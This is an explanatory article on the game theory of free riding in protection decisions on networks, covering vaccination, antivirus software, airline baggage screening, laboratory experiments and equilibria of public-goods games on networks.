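# Free riding on neighbours' protection: who buys, who abstains and why

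## The decision to buy protection when risk travels along links

Free riding on protection means leaving others to pay for safety that one also benefits from. It can arise wherever a loss can spread, as when an infection passes from person to person or a fire from one house to the next. Someone who pays to lower their own chance of such a loss also becomes less likely to pass it on, so the people around them are safer without paying and may decide they no longer need to pay. Game theorists describe this situation as a network of decision-makers, called agents, who may be people, computer owners or firms. An agent's neighbours are the agents it is directly linked to.

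Vaccination is the standard case. *Free-Riding Behavior in Vaccination Decisions* (Ibuka, Li and colleagues, 2014) describes people who avoid the cost of a vaccine while benefiting from the vaccination of others. Antivirus software protects a machine from infection and so keeps it from infecting its owner's contacts. *Strategic Investment in Protection in Networked Systems* (Leduc and Momot, 2017) analyses this case alongside vaccination. A homeowner who clears dry brush leaves less fuel for a wildfire heading towards the house next door, and *Interdependent security experiments* (Shafran, 2010) lists wildfire protection among the decisions with this structure.

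The study of free riding began with public goods, such as street lighting. One person's use of these goods leaves no less for others, and it is hard to exclude anyone. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem*, Paul Samuelson set out the conditions for producing such goods efficiently in 1954, and Mancur Olson published the first book-length study of free riding in 1965. Economists then applied the idea to vaccines. In *Externalities and compulsary vaccinations* (1991), Brito, Sheshinski and Intriligator disputed the conventional view that free riding justifies compulsion. In their models, forcing everyone to vaccinate is worse than free choice, though free choice is not the best arrangement either. In *Interdependent Security* (2003), Kunreuther and Heal applied the question to firms, starting with airlines, and named it "interdependent security".

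### The purchase rule

An agent with no neighbours faces a 10% chance of losing 1,000. The agent can buy protection, which is any action that lowers the probability of the loss. If protection is complete, that probability falls to zero, and the expected loss (the probability multiplied by the size of the loss) falls from 100 to zero. A risk-neutral agent, who cares only about the average outcome, will therefore pay any price below 100.

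The general rule is to buy protection if its price is below the fall in expected loss. Shafran compares the price with the loss multiplied by how much protection lowers the probability of that loss, for a given number of other buyers. If protection halved a 10% chance of losing 1,000, for example, it would be worth 50.

Real buyers may not be risk-neutral. Someone who dislikes uncertainty would pay more than 100 for complete protection because it removes all the uncertainty. It is less clear whether this dislike raises or lowers what they would pay for partial protection, because the worst outcome is then to pay and suffer the loss anyway, which a cautious person may be especially keen to avoid. The expected-loss rule is a baseline against which to compare behaviour.

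Unlike protection, insurance compensates an agent for a loss without changing the probability of the loss. An isolated agent might not much mind whether it had insurance or protection, but its neighbours would, because a computer owner insured against cyberattack can still pass on a virus, which working antivirus software makes less likely. Unless the insurer charges protected customers less, full insurance can even remove the reason to buy protection, since the agent expects to be fully compensated for any loss.

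### Adding neighbours

The agent now has neighbours, and each unprotected one adds an independent 10% chance of the same loss. The agent faces a direct risk, which does not come through a neighbour, and a contagion risk, which does. Complete protection stops both, and a protected neighbour passes nothing on. An unprotected agent avoids the loss only if none of the sources of risk causes it. With two unprotected neighbours, the chance of that is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 72.9%, so the chance of loss is 27.1%.

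| Unprotected neighbours | Chance of loss without protection | Value of complete protection | Choice at a price of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 100 | Do not buy |
| 1 | 19% | 190 | Do not buy |
| 2 | 27.1% | 271 | Buy |
| 3 | 34.4% | 344 | Buy |

At a price of 200, the agent buys protection only if at least two neighbours are unprotected. Each additional unprotected neighbour raises the value of protection by less (90, then 81, then 73) because the agent can lose the 1,000 only once, so a further source of risk matters only if none of the others causes the loss.

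Leduc and Momot give the general formula. If *p* is the direct risk and *q* the contagion risk, the total chance of loss is *p* + (1 − *p*)*q*. They set *q* = 1 − (1 − *rT*)^*d*, where *d* is the number of neighbours, *T* is the chance that any given neighbour suffers the loss, and *r* is the chance that a neighbour who suffers it passes it on. With *p* and *rT* both at 10% and two neighbours, *q* is 19% and the total is again 27.1%. Unlike the agent in the example, their agents cannot see which neighbours have bought protection. They know only how many neighbours they have, so they apply the same average *T* to each. *T* also varies in their model, because a neighbour's risk depends on what that neighbour's own neighbours do. The example keeps *T* fixed to simplify the arithmetic.

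A neighbour affects the value of protection in two ways. Being linked to an unprotected neighbour raises it, because there is more to be protected from. The neighbour's own purchase then lowers it again. An agent with three neighbours values protection at 344 if none of them has bought and at 100 if all of them have, which is exactly what it was worth to the agent with no neighbours at all. The number of links therefore does not settle how much an agent will pay. It sets the upper limit, and the neighbours' choices determine how far below that limit the value falls. (Some kinds of protection stop only the direct risk, and a neighbour's purchase can then make one's own more valuable; the next section takes them up.)

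### Spillovers, best responses and equilibrium

When one agent buys protection, other people's risk also falls. This reduction is a spillover, which economists call a positive externality, and its size depends on who else has bought. Suppose that the agent with three neighbours stays unprotected while they buy one after another. The first purchase lowers the agent's expected loss by 73, the second by 81 and the third by 90. The neighbours receive none of this benefit, so a purely self-interested buyer ignores it.

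Spillovers from protection meet both of Ibuka and colleagues' criteria for a public good, because the buyer cannot easily keep neighbours from benefiting and one neighbour's added safety does not reduce another's. Protection as a whole differs from a public good such as street lighting because the buyer gets a private benefit, often a large one, and other people benefit only if a chain of links connects them to the buyer. Who is linked to whom therefore matters, as well as how many people contribute.

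Because the value of buying depends on what others do, no single choice is always best. An agent's best response is the choice with the highest expected payoff given the others' choices. The last column of the table lists the best responses at a price of 200. A Nash equilibrium, or equilibrium for short, is a set of choices in which everyone's choice is a best response to everyone else's, so nobody can do better by changing only their own choice.

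In a group of three agents who are all linked to one another, each faces a 10% direct risk, an unprotected agent who suffers the loss always passes it on, and protection again costs 200. If nobody buys, each agent has two unprotected neighbours and values protection at 271, which is more than it costs. Once one agent buys, the other two each have only one unprotected neighbour, so they value protection at 190 and abstain. The buyer still has two unprotected neighbours, so protection remains worth buying. One buyer and two abstainers is therefore an equilibrium. There are three such equilibria, one for each possible buyer, and the payoffs do not determine which one occurs.

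There is also an equilibrium in which all three behave alike, but only if each chooses at random. If each buys with a probability of about 43%, the expected value of protection is 200 for everyone, and nobody gains by switching. *Optimal H1N1 vaccination strategies based on self-interest versus group interest* applies the same method to large populations, where the probability becomes the share of an age group that vaccinates. It finds that share by setting the payoff from vaccinating equal to the payoff from not vaccinating.

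The H1N1 paper also argues that universal vaccination cannot be an equilibrium, because anyone who skipped the vaccine would benefit from everyone else's immunity for free. This holds if all the risk comes through other people, but not if a direct risk remains and the price is low enough. In the three-agent example, protection is worth 100 even to someone whose neighbours have both bought it, so at a price of 80 all three buy. Leduc and Momot allow for a direct risk of disease, such as infection from livestock or insects.

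### Telling free riders from other abstainers

A free rider is someone who would buy if others did not, but abstains because the others' purchases already provide some of the benefit. Both abstainers in the three-agent equilibrium are free riders, since each would pay 200 for protection if nobody else did, but abstains because the third agent has bought it. Free riding can be hard to identify because it depends on what the abstainer would have done if others had not bought. It also depends on the price. An agent with three neighbours can free ride only at prices between 100 and 344. Below that range the agent buys regardless of what the neighbours do, and above it the agent never buys.

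If one of the three agents is removed, each of the remaining two has a single neighbour. Protection is then worth at most 190 to each, so neither buys at a price of 200. Nobody is free riding here, because neither agent would buy even with an unprotected neighbour. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy similarly distinguishes a free rider problem from actual free riding, which cannot occur if nobody contributes. The pair does have a free rider problem, because a purchase by either agent would cost 200 but save 280 in total, 190 for the buyer and 90 for the neighbour.

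Some authors would call both members of the pair free riders. The review *Free Riding in Healthcare Through a Game-Theoretic Lens* applies the term whenever vaccinating costs a person more than their private benefit but less than the private and external benefits combined. This definition is a sensible way to find purchases that would be worthwhile for the group, but it is less suited to explaining why people abstain, because it groups those who rely on their neighbours' protection with those whose neighbours have none.

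In experiments, a decision not to buy protection need not be free riding. In the baseline version of Shafran's game, seven players each stood to lose 24 cents and could pay 4 cents for protection. If none of the other six bought, paying lowered a player's chance of loss only from 40% to 38%, a gain of about half a cent. A player who expected the others to abstain and kept the 4 cents was following the purchase rule. In the network experiment in *Can the decoy effect increase cooperation in networks?* (Cerrone, Feri and colleagues, 2025), protection cost 32, more than the 10, 20 or 30 by which it cut the buyer's own expected loss.

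People may also abstain because they misjudge the odds. Suppose that an agent with two unprotected neighbours believes that each of the 10% chances is really 5%. Protection then seems worth about 143 instead of 271, so the agent turns it down at a price of 200, although buying is the best response. This is not free riding, because neither neighbour has bought protection. People can also make the opposite mistake. Shogren (1990), in *Impact of Self-Protection and Self-Insurance on Individual Response to Risk*, ran experimental markets for reducing risk and found that people overestimated the impact of unlikely events, though less so as they gained experience. People who make that error may buy protection that is not worth its price, and their purchases could hide some free riding in the totals.

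Some people may also abstain out of resentment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a reluctance to be the "sucker" whose contributions others ride on, which can stop people from contributing even when their own benefit would cover the cost. Such a person might refuse to pay 200 for protection worth 271 to them because their two neighbours would benefit for free.

A count of purchases doesn't distinguish free riders from these other abstainers, but free riders respond differently when their neighbours' behaviour changes. If the buyer in the three-agent example dropped out, a free rider with correct beliefs would see the value of protection rise from 190 to 271 and would start to pay the 200 for it. Someone who believed in the 5% chances would see the value rise from about 98 to 143 and still would not buy.

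## When a neighbour's protection replaces one's own and when it adds to its value

In the examples so far, purchases have been strategic substitutes, meaning that each purchase by a neighbour lowers the value of an agent's own protection. Purchases are strategic complements when a neighbour's purchase raises that value.

Agents who follow the purchase rule can free ride only when purchases are substitutes. A free rider abstains because the neighbours have bought, so their purchases must have lowered the value of protection from above its price to below it. If purchases are complements, the neighbours' purchases can only raise that value. An agent who would buy among unprotected neighbours will also buy among protected ones, so nobody free rides. Whether purchases are substitutes or complements depends on what the protection stops.

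### One pair of agents and two kinds of protection

Two linked agents can each lose 1,000, as before only once. Each faces a direct risk of 20%, and an unprotected neighbour adds an independent 20% chance of the loss. Total protection, such as a vaccine, stops both risks, while direct-risk protection stops only the direct one. In this pair, an agent who buys either kind poses no risk to the neighbour.

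| Protection | Neighbour | Chance of loss without buying | Chance of loss after buying | Value of buying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total | Protected | 20% | 0% | 200 |
| Total | Unprotected | 36% | 0% | 360 |
| Direct-risk | Protected | 20% | 0% | 200 |
| Direct-risk | Unprotected | 36% | 20% | 160 |

If neither agent has protection, each has a 36% chance of loss (1 − 0.8 × 0.8). Total protection removes this risk entirely and is worth 360. Direct-risk protection leaves the 20% risk from the neighbour, so it removes 16 percentage points and is worth 160. That is 40 less than it would be worth if the neighbour were protected, because both risks strike 4% of the time, and stopping only one of them then does not prevent the loss.

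Suppose that total protection costs 250. It is worth 360 to an agent whose neighbour abstains and 200 to one whose neighbour buys, so unless the agents choose at random, exactly one buys and the other free rides. Direct-risk protection has the opposite pattern. It is worth 160 to an agent whose neighbour abstains and 200 to one whose neighbour buys, so at a price of 185 either both agents buy or neither does.

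### Airline security and coordination failure

Kunreuther and Heal developed the direct-risk case for airlines that screen the bags passengers check in with them but not the bags transferred from other carriers. Their example is the bomb that destroyed Pan Am flight 103 over Lockerbie in 1988. It was in a bag checked in at Malta, which reached the aircraft in London via Frankfurt without being inspected at either transfer airport. An airline that screens its own passengers' bags would remain open to such an attack.

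In Kunreuther and Heal's model, *p* is the chance that an unscreened bag explodes on the airline's own plane, *q* is the chance that the other airline, if it does not screen, passes on a bag that explodes, and *L* is the loss from an explosion. Screening is worth *pL* to an airline if the other airline screens and *p*(1 − *q*)*L* if it does not. If screening costs less than the lower value, both airlines screen, and if it costs more than the higher value, neither does. If the cost is between the two values, there is one equilibrium in which both screen and another in which neither does. In their example, *pL* is 200 and *q* is 10%, so the lower value is 180. Screening costs 185, so both equilibria are possible.

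If neither airline screens at that price, the outcome is a coordination failure, in which both would be better off in another equilibrium but neither gains by changing its choice alone. With a *q* of 20%, the airlines lose 360 each on average when they could be safe for 185 each. This is not free riding, though a count of purchases might suggest it, because neither airline has bought any protection for the other to ride on. Each would also start screening if the other did, whereas a free rider stops buying when others start.

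An airline that doubts the other will screen can still reasonably abstain. Screening is worth 160 plus 40 times the probability that the other airline screens, so a price of 185 is justified only if that probability is at least 62.5%. An airline that screens alone also does worst of all, because it pays 185 and still faces an expected loss of 200 from the other's bags, a total of 385. Shafran, whose experiment appears below, calls the equilibrium in which nobody buys "secure" because abstaining has the better worst case.

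At the higher price of 250, direct-risk protection is not worth buying whatever the neighbour does, yet both airlines would be better off paying 250 each than losing 360 each. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone's best choice leaves everyone worse off than if all had chosen differently. The airlines have no second equilibrium to move to, so reassuring each about the other's intentions would not help. As with the pair in the previous section, neither airline is a free rider.

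One agent may also buy while the other abstains, if their prices differ. Kunreuther and Heal show that this requires one price above *pL* and the other below *p*(1 − *q*)*L*. If screening costs one airline 210 and the other 150, only the second screens. The first benefits from its neighbour's screening, but would not have screened even without it. An unprotected agent next to a protected one is therefore not necessarily free riding.

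With more agents, the result depends on whether the same threat can strike more than once. A bomb can explode on only one plane, so Kunreuther and Heal divide the risk from each unscreened airline among the others. In the example with ten airlines, screening is worth about 163 to an airline when none of the others screen, close to the 160 for a pair. A computer virus, by contrast, can infect every machine on a network. If each of nine unprotected machines adds its own 20% chance of infecting a tenth, protecting the tenth against direct infection is worth only about 27, and this value approaches zero as the network grows.

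### Three classes of protection

Leduc and Momot add a third class, contagion-only protection, and give a formula for the chance of loss in each class. As before, *p* is the direct risk and *q* is the contagion risk. *a* is 1 if the agent buys protection and 0 if not, and *k* is the effectiveness of protection, from 0 (useless) to 1 (complete). The third column is the chance of loss without protection minus the chance with it. Multiplying this difference by the size of the loss gives the value of buying.

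| Protection | Chance of loss | Fall in that chance from buying | Neighbours' purchases are |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | [*p* + (1 − *p*)*q*](1 − *ka*) | *k*[*p* + (1 − *p*)*q*] | Substitutes |
| Direct-risk | *p*(1 − *ka*) + [1 − *p*(1 − *ka*)]*q* | *kp*(1 − *q*) | Complements |
| Contagion-only | *p* + (1 − *p*)*q*(1 − *ka*) | *k*(1 − *p*)*q* | Substitutes |

Neighbours' purchases lower *q*, which reduces the benefit of total and contagion-only protection because there is less contagion to stop. A lower *q* increases the benefit of direct-risk protection, because the buyer is less likely to suffer the loss through contagion anyway. With *k* at 1, *p* at 20% and *q* at 0 or 20%, the formulas for total and direct-risk protection give the four values in the example.

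Leduc and Momot's example of contagion-only protection is condoms, which guard against HIV from a partner but not from an infected hospital syringe. This kind of protection creates no free riding between two isolated agents, because a neighbour who buys it can still suffer a direct loss and pass it on. In the example it is worth 160 whether or not the neighbour has it. A neighbour's purchase has a spillover only in a longer chain. Suppose three agents stand in a line, each with a 20% direct risk, and losses always spread to unprotected neighbours. Contagion-only protection is worth 288 to the agent at one end if the middle agent has none. If the middle agent buys it, losses from the far end no longer reach the first agent, and the value falls to 160.

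The class depends on both the product and the threat. Leduc and Momot treat antivirus software with a firewall as total protection, because it guards against both direct attacks and infected messages. They treat two-factor authentication, which requires a code from the user's phone as well as a password, as direct-risk protection, because it keeps a stranger out of an email account but does not help a user who opens an infected attachment from a friend. Two people's purchases on the same email network can therefore be substitutes if they are buying antivirus software and complements if they are buying two-factor authentication.

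In Leduc and Momot's model, where agents know only their own number of links, total and contagion-only protection each have a single equilibrium, but direct-risk protection can have several. These can be ranked by how much protection agents buy, and nobody is worse off in a higher-ranked one, so Leduc and Momot call the lowest a coordination failure. The type of protection also determines whether agents with many links or those with few buy it, as a later section explains.

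When a threat becomes more infectious, more agents buy total protection, but not enough to cancel the added danger. Fewer buy direct-risk protection, because agents expect to suffer from their neighbours' losses anyway, and this drop in protection increases the danger further. When direct-risk protection improves, more agents buy it, which makes it worth more to the rest. Leduc and Momot state that when total protection improves, fewer agents buy it. This can happen where protection is already common and the improvement makes neighbours much safer, but it cannot be true in general, since nobody pays for protection that does nothing.

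### Strong and weak protection

Much real protection reduces contagion without stopping it. *Coordination in Network Security Games* (Lelarge, 2012) models computers on a large random network, where buyers are always safe from direct attack. Strong protection also stops infected neighbours from harming a buyer, so it is a form of total protection. Weak protection lowers a buyer's chance of catching an infection from each infected neighbour, but not to zero. If it did not lower that chance at all, it would be direct-risk protection.

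In Lelarge's numerical example, computers have ten neighbours on average and a direct risk of 1%. An infected neighbour has a 50% chance of infecting an unprotected computer, which weak protection cuts to 10%. Solving the model's equations for these numbers gives the following values of protection, as a percentage of the possible loss.

| Share of others protected | Value of strong protection | Value of weak protection |
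|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 36% |
| Half | 89% | 45% |
| Nine in ten | 2% | 53% |
| All | 1% | 1% |

Strong protection loses value as more people buy it, while weak protection first gains value and then loses it. When nobody else is protected, infection is so common that a computer with weak protection still has a 63% chance of catching it. As more people buy weak protection, that risk falls and the protection becomes more useful, so neighbours' protection complements one's own. Once almost everyone has bought it, there is little infection left to stop, and neighbours' protection substitutes for one's own.

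If weak protection costs 40% of the loss, nobody buys it when nobody else does, because it is then worth only 36% of the loss. If about a quarter of the population can be brought to buy it, it becomes worth its price to others, and purchases can grow until about 97% of people are protected. Lelarge calls the share needed to start this growth a critical mass. At the same price, therefore, coordination failure can keep everyone from buying, or free riding can keep the last 3% or so from buying once most others have.

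Lelarge also separates two effects of a purchase. It has a total effect if it benefits others who have bought, and a marginal effect if it makes others more willing to buy. Weak protection always has the total effect, but it has the marginal effect only while its value is rising. One therefore cannot tell from a spillover alone whether the people who receive it will buy less.

### Total effort, weakest link and best shot

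Economists also use an older classification, which Jack Hirshleifer developed for public goods and Hal Varian applied to the reliability of computer systems. It sorts cases by how individual contributions combine to produce a result that everyone shares, such as whether a town floods. Suppose that two agents face the same 36% chance of losing 1,000 each.

In the weakest-link case, the least protected agent determines everyone's safety, as the lowest stretch of a flood wall determines whether water gets in. A purchase is worth 360 if the other agent also buys and nothing otherwise, so the two purchases are pure complements. In the best-shot case, the best-protected agent determines everyone's safety, as when a single successful interceptor destroys an incoming missile. A purchase is worth 360 if the other agent abstains and nothing otherwise, so at any price below 360 one agent buys and the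 other free rides.

In the total-effort case, safety depends on the sum of the contributions, and whether purchases are substitutes depends on how much each extra one adds. If the first purchase cuts the risk by 24 percentage points and the second by 12, buying is worth 240 to an agent whose neighbour abstains and 120 to one whose neighbour buys, so the purchases are substitutes. If each cuts the risk by 18 points, buying is worth 180 whatever the neighbour does, and there is no free riding in the sense used here.

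Direct-risk protection resembles the weakest-link case, especially when losses always spread, and the resemblance grows with the direct risk. If every unprotected agent were certain to suffer a loss and pass it on, protection would be worth nothing until everyone had it. Total protection resembles the best-shot case in that one agent's purchase can lead another to abstain. But a neighbour's vaccine leaves an agent exposed to direct risk, so a second purchase still has some value.

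### Experiments with strategic complements

In *Deterministic and Stochastic Prisoner's Dilemma Games* (2007), Kunreuther, Silvasi and colleagues tested direct-risk protection on 520 people, most of them undergraduates. A computer paired the players anonymously for ten rounds and then formed new pairs. In each round a player could pay 12 talers, an invented currency, for protection. For 104 players the losses were certain, with both members of a pair losing 10 talers if one had abstained and 16 if both had. For the rest, losses depended on chance. Depending on the version, an unprotected player had a 20% chance of causing both to lose 50, a 40% chance of causing both to lose 25 or a 60% chance of causing both to lose 19.

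The purchases were complements. When losses were certain, buying saved a player 10 if the partner also bought and 6 if not. Protection cost 12, so abstaining was the best choice in any single round. But each player lost 12 if both bought and 16 if both abstained. The experiment was therefore a prisoner's dilemma, and it measured willingness to cooperate rather than free riding or coordination.

Players bought protection in 57% of their decisions when losses were certain. When losses depended on chance, they bought in 31% of decisions if they learned what their partner had done and in 35% if they learned only whether they had suffered a loss. Expected losses do not explain the gap, because players bought only 26% of the time in the 20% version, where two abstainers lost 18 on average, more than in the game with certain losses. Caution does not readily explain it either, since a cautious player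 with a protected partner would have an extra reason to pay 12 and avoid a possible loss of 50.

The results suggest that partners found it harder to keep each other buying when losses depended on chance. When losses were certain, experienced players bought fairly often until a sharp drop in the last two rounds, when there was little future cooperation left to protect. When losses depended on chance, a player could abstain and see no loss. At a 20% risk, no loss occurred four times out of five. Among players who had abstained while their partner bought, the odds of buying in the next round were about 1.67 times as high if a loss had occurred as if it had not.

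Shafran tested a game with two equilibria, so players could fail to coordinate. The 95 participants were University of Colorado students, who played 15 rounds in fixed groups. The version with no subsidy was the game described earlier, in which protection cost 4 cents. It was worth far less than that to a player if the other six all abstained, and 4.8 cents if they all bought. One group of treatments halved the price for everyone. Another simulated a group of seven in which two members had free protection and five people chose whether to buy at full price.

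| Version | Price | Other buyers needed to make buying worthwhile | No-buy share |
|---|---|---|---|
| No subsidy | 4 cents | 5 of 6 | 63% |
| Half price for everyone | 2 cents | 3 of 6 | 37% |
| Two members already protected | 4 cents | 3 of the other 4 | 57% |

The 63% abstention rate in the unsubsidised game follows from Shafran's estimate that halving the price raised purchases by about 26 percentage points. At that rate, a player could expect about two of the other six to buy, which made protection worth roughly 2 cents. Since it cost 4 cents, most abstainers were right not to buy, and the buyers overpaid. At half price, the average player could expect nearly four others to buy, which made protection worth about 3 cents, more than its price of 2 cents. Abstainers therefore tended to lose by not buying, but they were not free riding, because more purchases by others made buying more attractive.

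Shafran tested complementarity most directly by protecting two members for free, which should have made buying more attractive to the other five. The share not buying fell by only about 6 percentage points, and the fall was not statistically significant once Shafran allowed for differences between groups. Players were also no more likely to buy after a round in which buying would have been the best response. They reacted more to luck. Those who had abstained and suffered a loss were about 9 percentage points more likely to buy in the next round than those who had abstained and did not.

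Groups reached one of the two equilibria in only about 3% of rounds. Shafran then had ten of the groups play a simpler game with the same expected payoffs, in which both options were free and differed only in the chance of loss. They reached an equilibrium in 10 of 100 rounds, and in 4 of 100 after returning to the original game. Having to weigh a certain price against an uncertain loss seems to have made coordination harder. Even in the simpler game, though, players usually split between the two options. This split resembles what would be expected if a neighbour's protection replaced one's own, although the payoffs in Shafran's game gave nobody a reason to free ride.

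Hess, Holt and Smith (2007), in *Coordination of strategic responses to security threats*, also studied a security game with a high-protection and a low-protection equilibrium. Coordination failures were widespread when players decided simultaneously, but less common when they could decide in an order of their own choosing. Kunreuther and colleagues, describing an earlier version of the study, add that the groups had four members, who saw each decision as soon as someone made it. Players also coordinated on high protection more often when their own purchase could prevent the largest single threat to them.

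The two-agent case shows why it can help for agents to see each other's decisions. With direct-risk protection at 185, an agent who buys first makes buying worthwhile for the other, and both end up safe. With total protection at 250, the first mover does better by abstaining. The other agent then has an unprotected neighbour and pays 250, while the first mover pays nothing and faces an expected loss of only 200.

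## Who buys and who free rides when everyone knows the network

When two agents are identical, nothing about them determines which one buys and which free rides. In a larger network, agents occupy different positions, and the links limit who can free ride on whom. In *Public goods in networks*, Bramoullé and Kranton (2007) worked out those limits for local public goods, which benefit only their providers and the providers' neighbours. Their main example is innovation, as when a farmer tries a new crop and learns something that neighbouring farmers can use. In the model, all agents know the whole network and choose at the same time.

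### Topping up what neighbours provide

Each agent chooses an effort of zero or more. An agent who provides effort *x* at a cost of *c* per unit, and whose neighbours together provide *y*, receives a payoff of *b*(*x* + *y*) − *cx*. The benefit *b* rises with total effort, but each further unit adds less than the one before. An agent with no neighbours would provide *e*\*, the effort at which the benefit of a little more equals its cost.

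An agent with neighbours wants the same total effort, *e*\*, as one without neighbours, but doesn't mind who provides it. The agent's best response is to make up the difference if the neighbours provide less than *e*\*, and to provide nothing otherwise. Efforts are strategic substitutes, and each unit of a neighbour's effort fully replaces a unit of the agent's own.

Rosenkranz and Weitzel (2011) used a version of this game in the laboratory in *Network Structure and Strategic Investments*, and their numbers serve as an example here. The benefit was 72.13 × ln(1 + total effort), so one unit was worth 50 points, two were worth 79 and three were worth 100. Each unit cost about 36 points. At a total of one unit, a little more effort is worth exactly what it costs, so *e*\* is 1. An agent alone provides one unit and earns 14 points. An agent whose neighbour provides a full unit earns 50 points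 by providing nothing, and one whose neighbour provides 0.6 adds the remaining 0.4.

### Why providers are never neighbours

In a specialised equilibrium, every agent provides either *e*\* or nothing. Bramoullé and Kranton describe where the providers can be with a concept from graph theory, the maximal independent set. An independent set is a group of agents in which no two are neighbours. It is maximal if nobody else can join, because everyone outside the set has at least one neighbour inside it.

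The providers in a specialised equilibrium always form a maximal independent set. Kundu and Pandey (2021), in *Multiple Public Goods in Networks*, prove this in two steps:

1. Two providers cannot be neighbours. Each would have access to at least 2*e*\*, counting their own effort, and would gain by cutting back.
2. Nobody who provides nothing can lack a providing neighbour. Such an agent would have access to no effort at all and would gain by providing *e*\*.

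Conversely, if the agents in a maximal independent set each provide *e*\* and the others provide nothing, no agent has a reason to change. The providers receive nothing from their neighbours, and the others already receive at least *e*\* from theirs.

Every network has a specialised equilibrium, because one can always build a maximal independent set. To do so, we pick any agent as a provider, make all of that agent's neighbours free riders, and repeat with the remaining agents until nobody is left. Starting with a different agent can produce a different equilibrium. If four agents, A, B, C and D, stand in a line, the providers can be A and C, A and D, or B and D. B cannot be the only provider, because D would have no neighbour who provides. Bramoullé and Kranton (2015) point out in *Games Played on Networks* that the number of such equilibria can grow exponentially with the number of agents.

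In other equilibria, some agents provide only part of *e*\*. For example, two neighbours can split one unit in any proportion, because each tops up the other's effort to exactly one unit.

### The star

A star has one centre and *n* − 1 outer agents, each linked only to the centre. It has two maximal independent sets, the centre alone and all the outer agents. If the centre buys, every outer agent free rides and the no-buy share is (*n* − 1)/*n*. If the outer agents buy, only the centre free rides and the share is 1/*n*. With ten agents, the same network and payoffs can therefore produce a no-buy share of 90% or 10%.

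A star with at least two outer agents has no equilibrium between these two extremes. If the centre provided half a unit, each outer agent would add the other half. The centre would then receive at least a full unit from them and stop providing.

In a star of four with Rosenkranz and Weitzel's payoffs, the agents earn a total of 164 points if the centre provides (14 for the centre and 50 for each of the others), but only 142 if the outer agents provide (100 for the centre and 14 for each of the others). In any star of *n* agents with more than one outer agent, the total is higher when the centre provides. Having the outer agents provide instead takes *n* − 2 more units of effort, which benefit only the centre, and the centre values them at less than they cost.

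### Which equilibrium survives a small disturbance

Suppose the centre of the four-agent star is providing one unit when an outer agent provides 0.1 by mistake, and the centre and the outer agents then respond in turn.

| Step | Centre provides | Each outer agent then provides |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 |

Whenever the centre cuts back, each of the three outer agents replaces the missing effort, so the centre receives three times what it withdrew and cuts back further. The group ends up in the other equilibrium, where each outer agent provides 1 and the centre provides nothing. This equilibrium withstands the same kind of mistake. If one outer agent slips from 1 to 0.9, the centre still receives 2.9 units and still provides nothing, so the outer agent goes back to 1. The surviving equilibrium therefore has the lower no-buy share and the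 lower total payoff.

Bramoullé and Kranton generalised this in 2007. In their analysis, an equilibrium is stable only if it is specialised and every free rider has at least two providing neighbours. If one provider cuts back slightly, the free rider still gets enough from another and does not react.

Many networks have no equilibrium that meets this condition. In the complete network, for example, everyone is linked to everyone else, so a specialised equilibrium can have only one provider. Bervoets and Faure (2018), in *Stability in Games with Continua of Equilibria*, argue that the condition is too strict because it considers each equilibrium separately. If two neighbours each provide half a unit and one accidentally raises this to 0.6, the other cuts back to 0.4 and both stay there. The new split is also an equilibrium, so no single split is stable, but the continuous set of all possible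 splits is. Bervoets and Faure found that at least 99.5% of the 11.7 million different connected networks of ten agents have a continuous set of equilibria.

Their revised test requires that, in a specialised equilibrium, all the free riders who depend solely on the same provider be neighbours of one another. A connected set of equilibria is stable if it contains at least one specialised equilibrium and every specialised equilibrium in it passes the test. When a provider cuts back, dependants who are all neighbours share the task of making up the shortfall. If two of them are not neighbours, each makes up the whole shortfall, so the provider receives more than it withdrew and cuts back again. In a star, the equilibrium in which the centre provides fails the test because the centre's dependants are not linked, while the one in which the outer agents provide passes because the centre does not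 depend on any one of them.

Under this test, every network has at least one stable set of equilibria, because any set that includes a largest possible independent set of providers qualifies. If one of those providers had two dependants who were not neighbours of each other, replacing the provider with those two would give a larger independent set, which is impossible.

The result assumes that agents adjust gradually or one at a time. If the two neighbours providing 0.5 and 0.6 both respond at the same time, they move to 0.4 and 0.5, then back to 0.5 and 0.6, and never settle.

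### How a new link can reduce protection

A new link gives two agents access to each other's effort. If nobody changes their effort in response, the link can only help them. But if both are providers, they no longer need two units between them.

In a network of four agents where every pair but one is linked, the best equilibrium has the two unlinked agents each provide one unit and earn 14 points, while the other two free ride on both units and earn 79. The average is 46.6. If the two providers become neighbours, the network is complete and equilibrium allows only one unit in total, so the average falls to 41. The group saves the 36-point cost of one unit, but the two original free riders each lose a unit worth 29 points to them, about 58 combined.

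A link between a provider and a free rider does no such harm. If B and D provide in the line of four, A has access only to B's unit. Linking A to D gives A a second unit without changing anyone's best response, and the average payoff rises from 39.3 to 46.6. So whether a link does harm depends on whom it joins. Bramoullé and Kranton conclude that overall welfare can be higher when some links in a network are missing.

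A new link can never raise the highest total effort possible in equilibrium. Pandit and Kulkarni (2016), in *Refinement of the Equilibrium of Public Goods Games over Networks*, prove that a specialised equilibrium with the largest possible independent set of providers achieves this maximum. Adding a link cannot create a larger independent set, because any agents who are unlinked afterwards were also unlinked before. The actual total may still rise, since a new link can move a group from an equilibrium with few providers to one with more.

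### All-or-nothing choices

Vaccination is all or nothing, unlike clearing brush, which a homeowner can do in any amount. If agents can provide only one unit or nothing, and one unit is all that anyone needs, every neighbourhood becomes a best-shot game. The equilibria without random choices are then exactly the maximal independent sets. Two neighbours have only two such equilibria, in which one or the other provides the unit, instead of a continuous range of ways to split it.

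Allouch and King (2019), in *Constrained public goods in networks*, study a related case in which each agent can provide at most one unit, perhaps because money or time is short, but wants access to *k* units in total, where *k* may be more than one. Agents can still provide fractions of a unit, but Allouch and King look for equilibria in which everyone provides either a full unit or nothing.

If *k* is a whole number, every network has such an equilibrium. Each provider has at most *k* − 1 providing neighbours, and each free rider has at least *k*, so providers can be neighbours when *k* is 2 or more. In a complete network of four with *k* at 2, any two agents provide and the other two free ride. In a star of four with the same *k*, the centre's provision alone is no longer enough for the outer agents, so they all provide and the centre free rides. When *k* is 4 or more, all four agents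 provide in either network.

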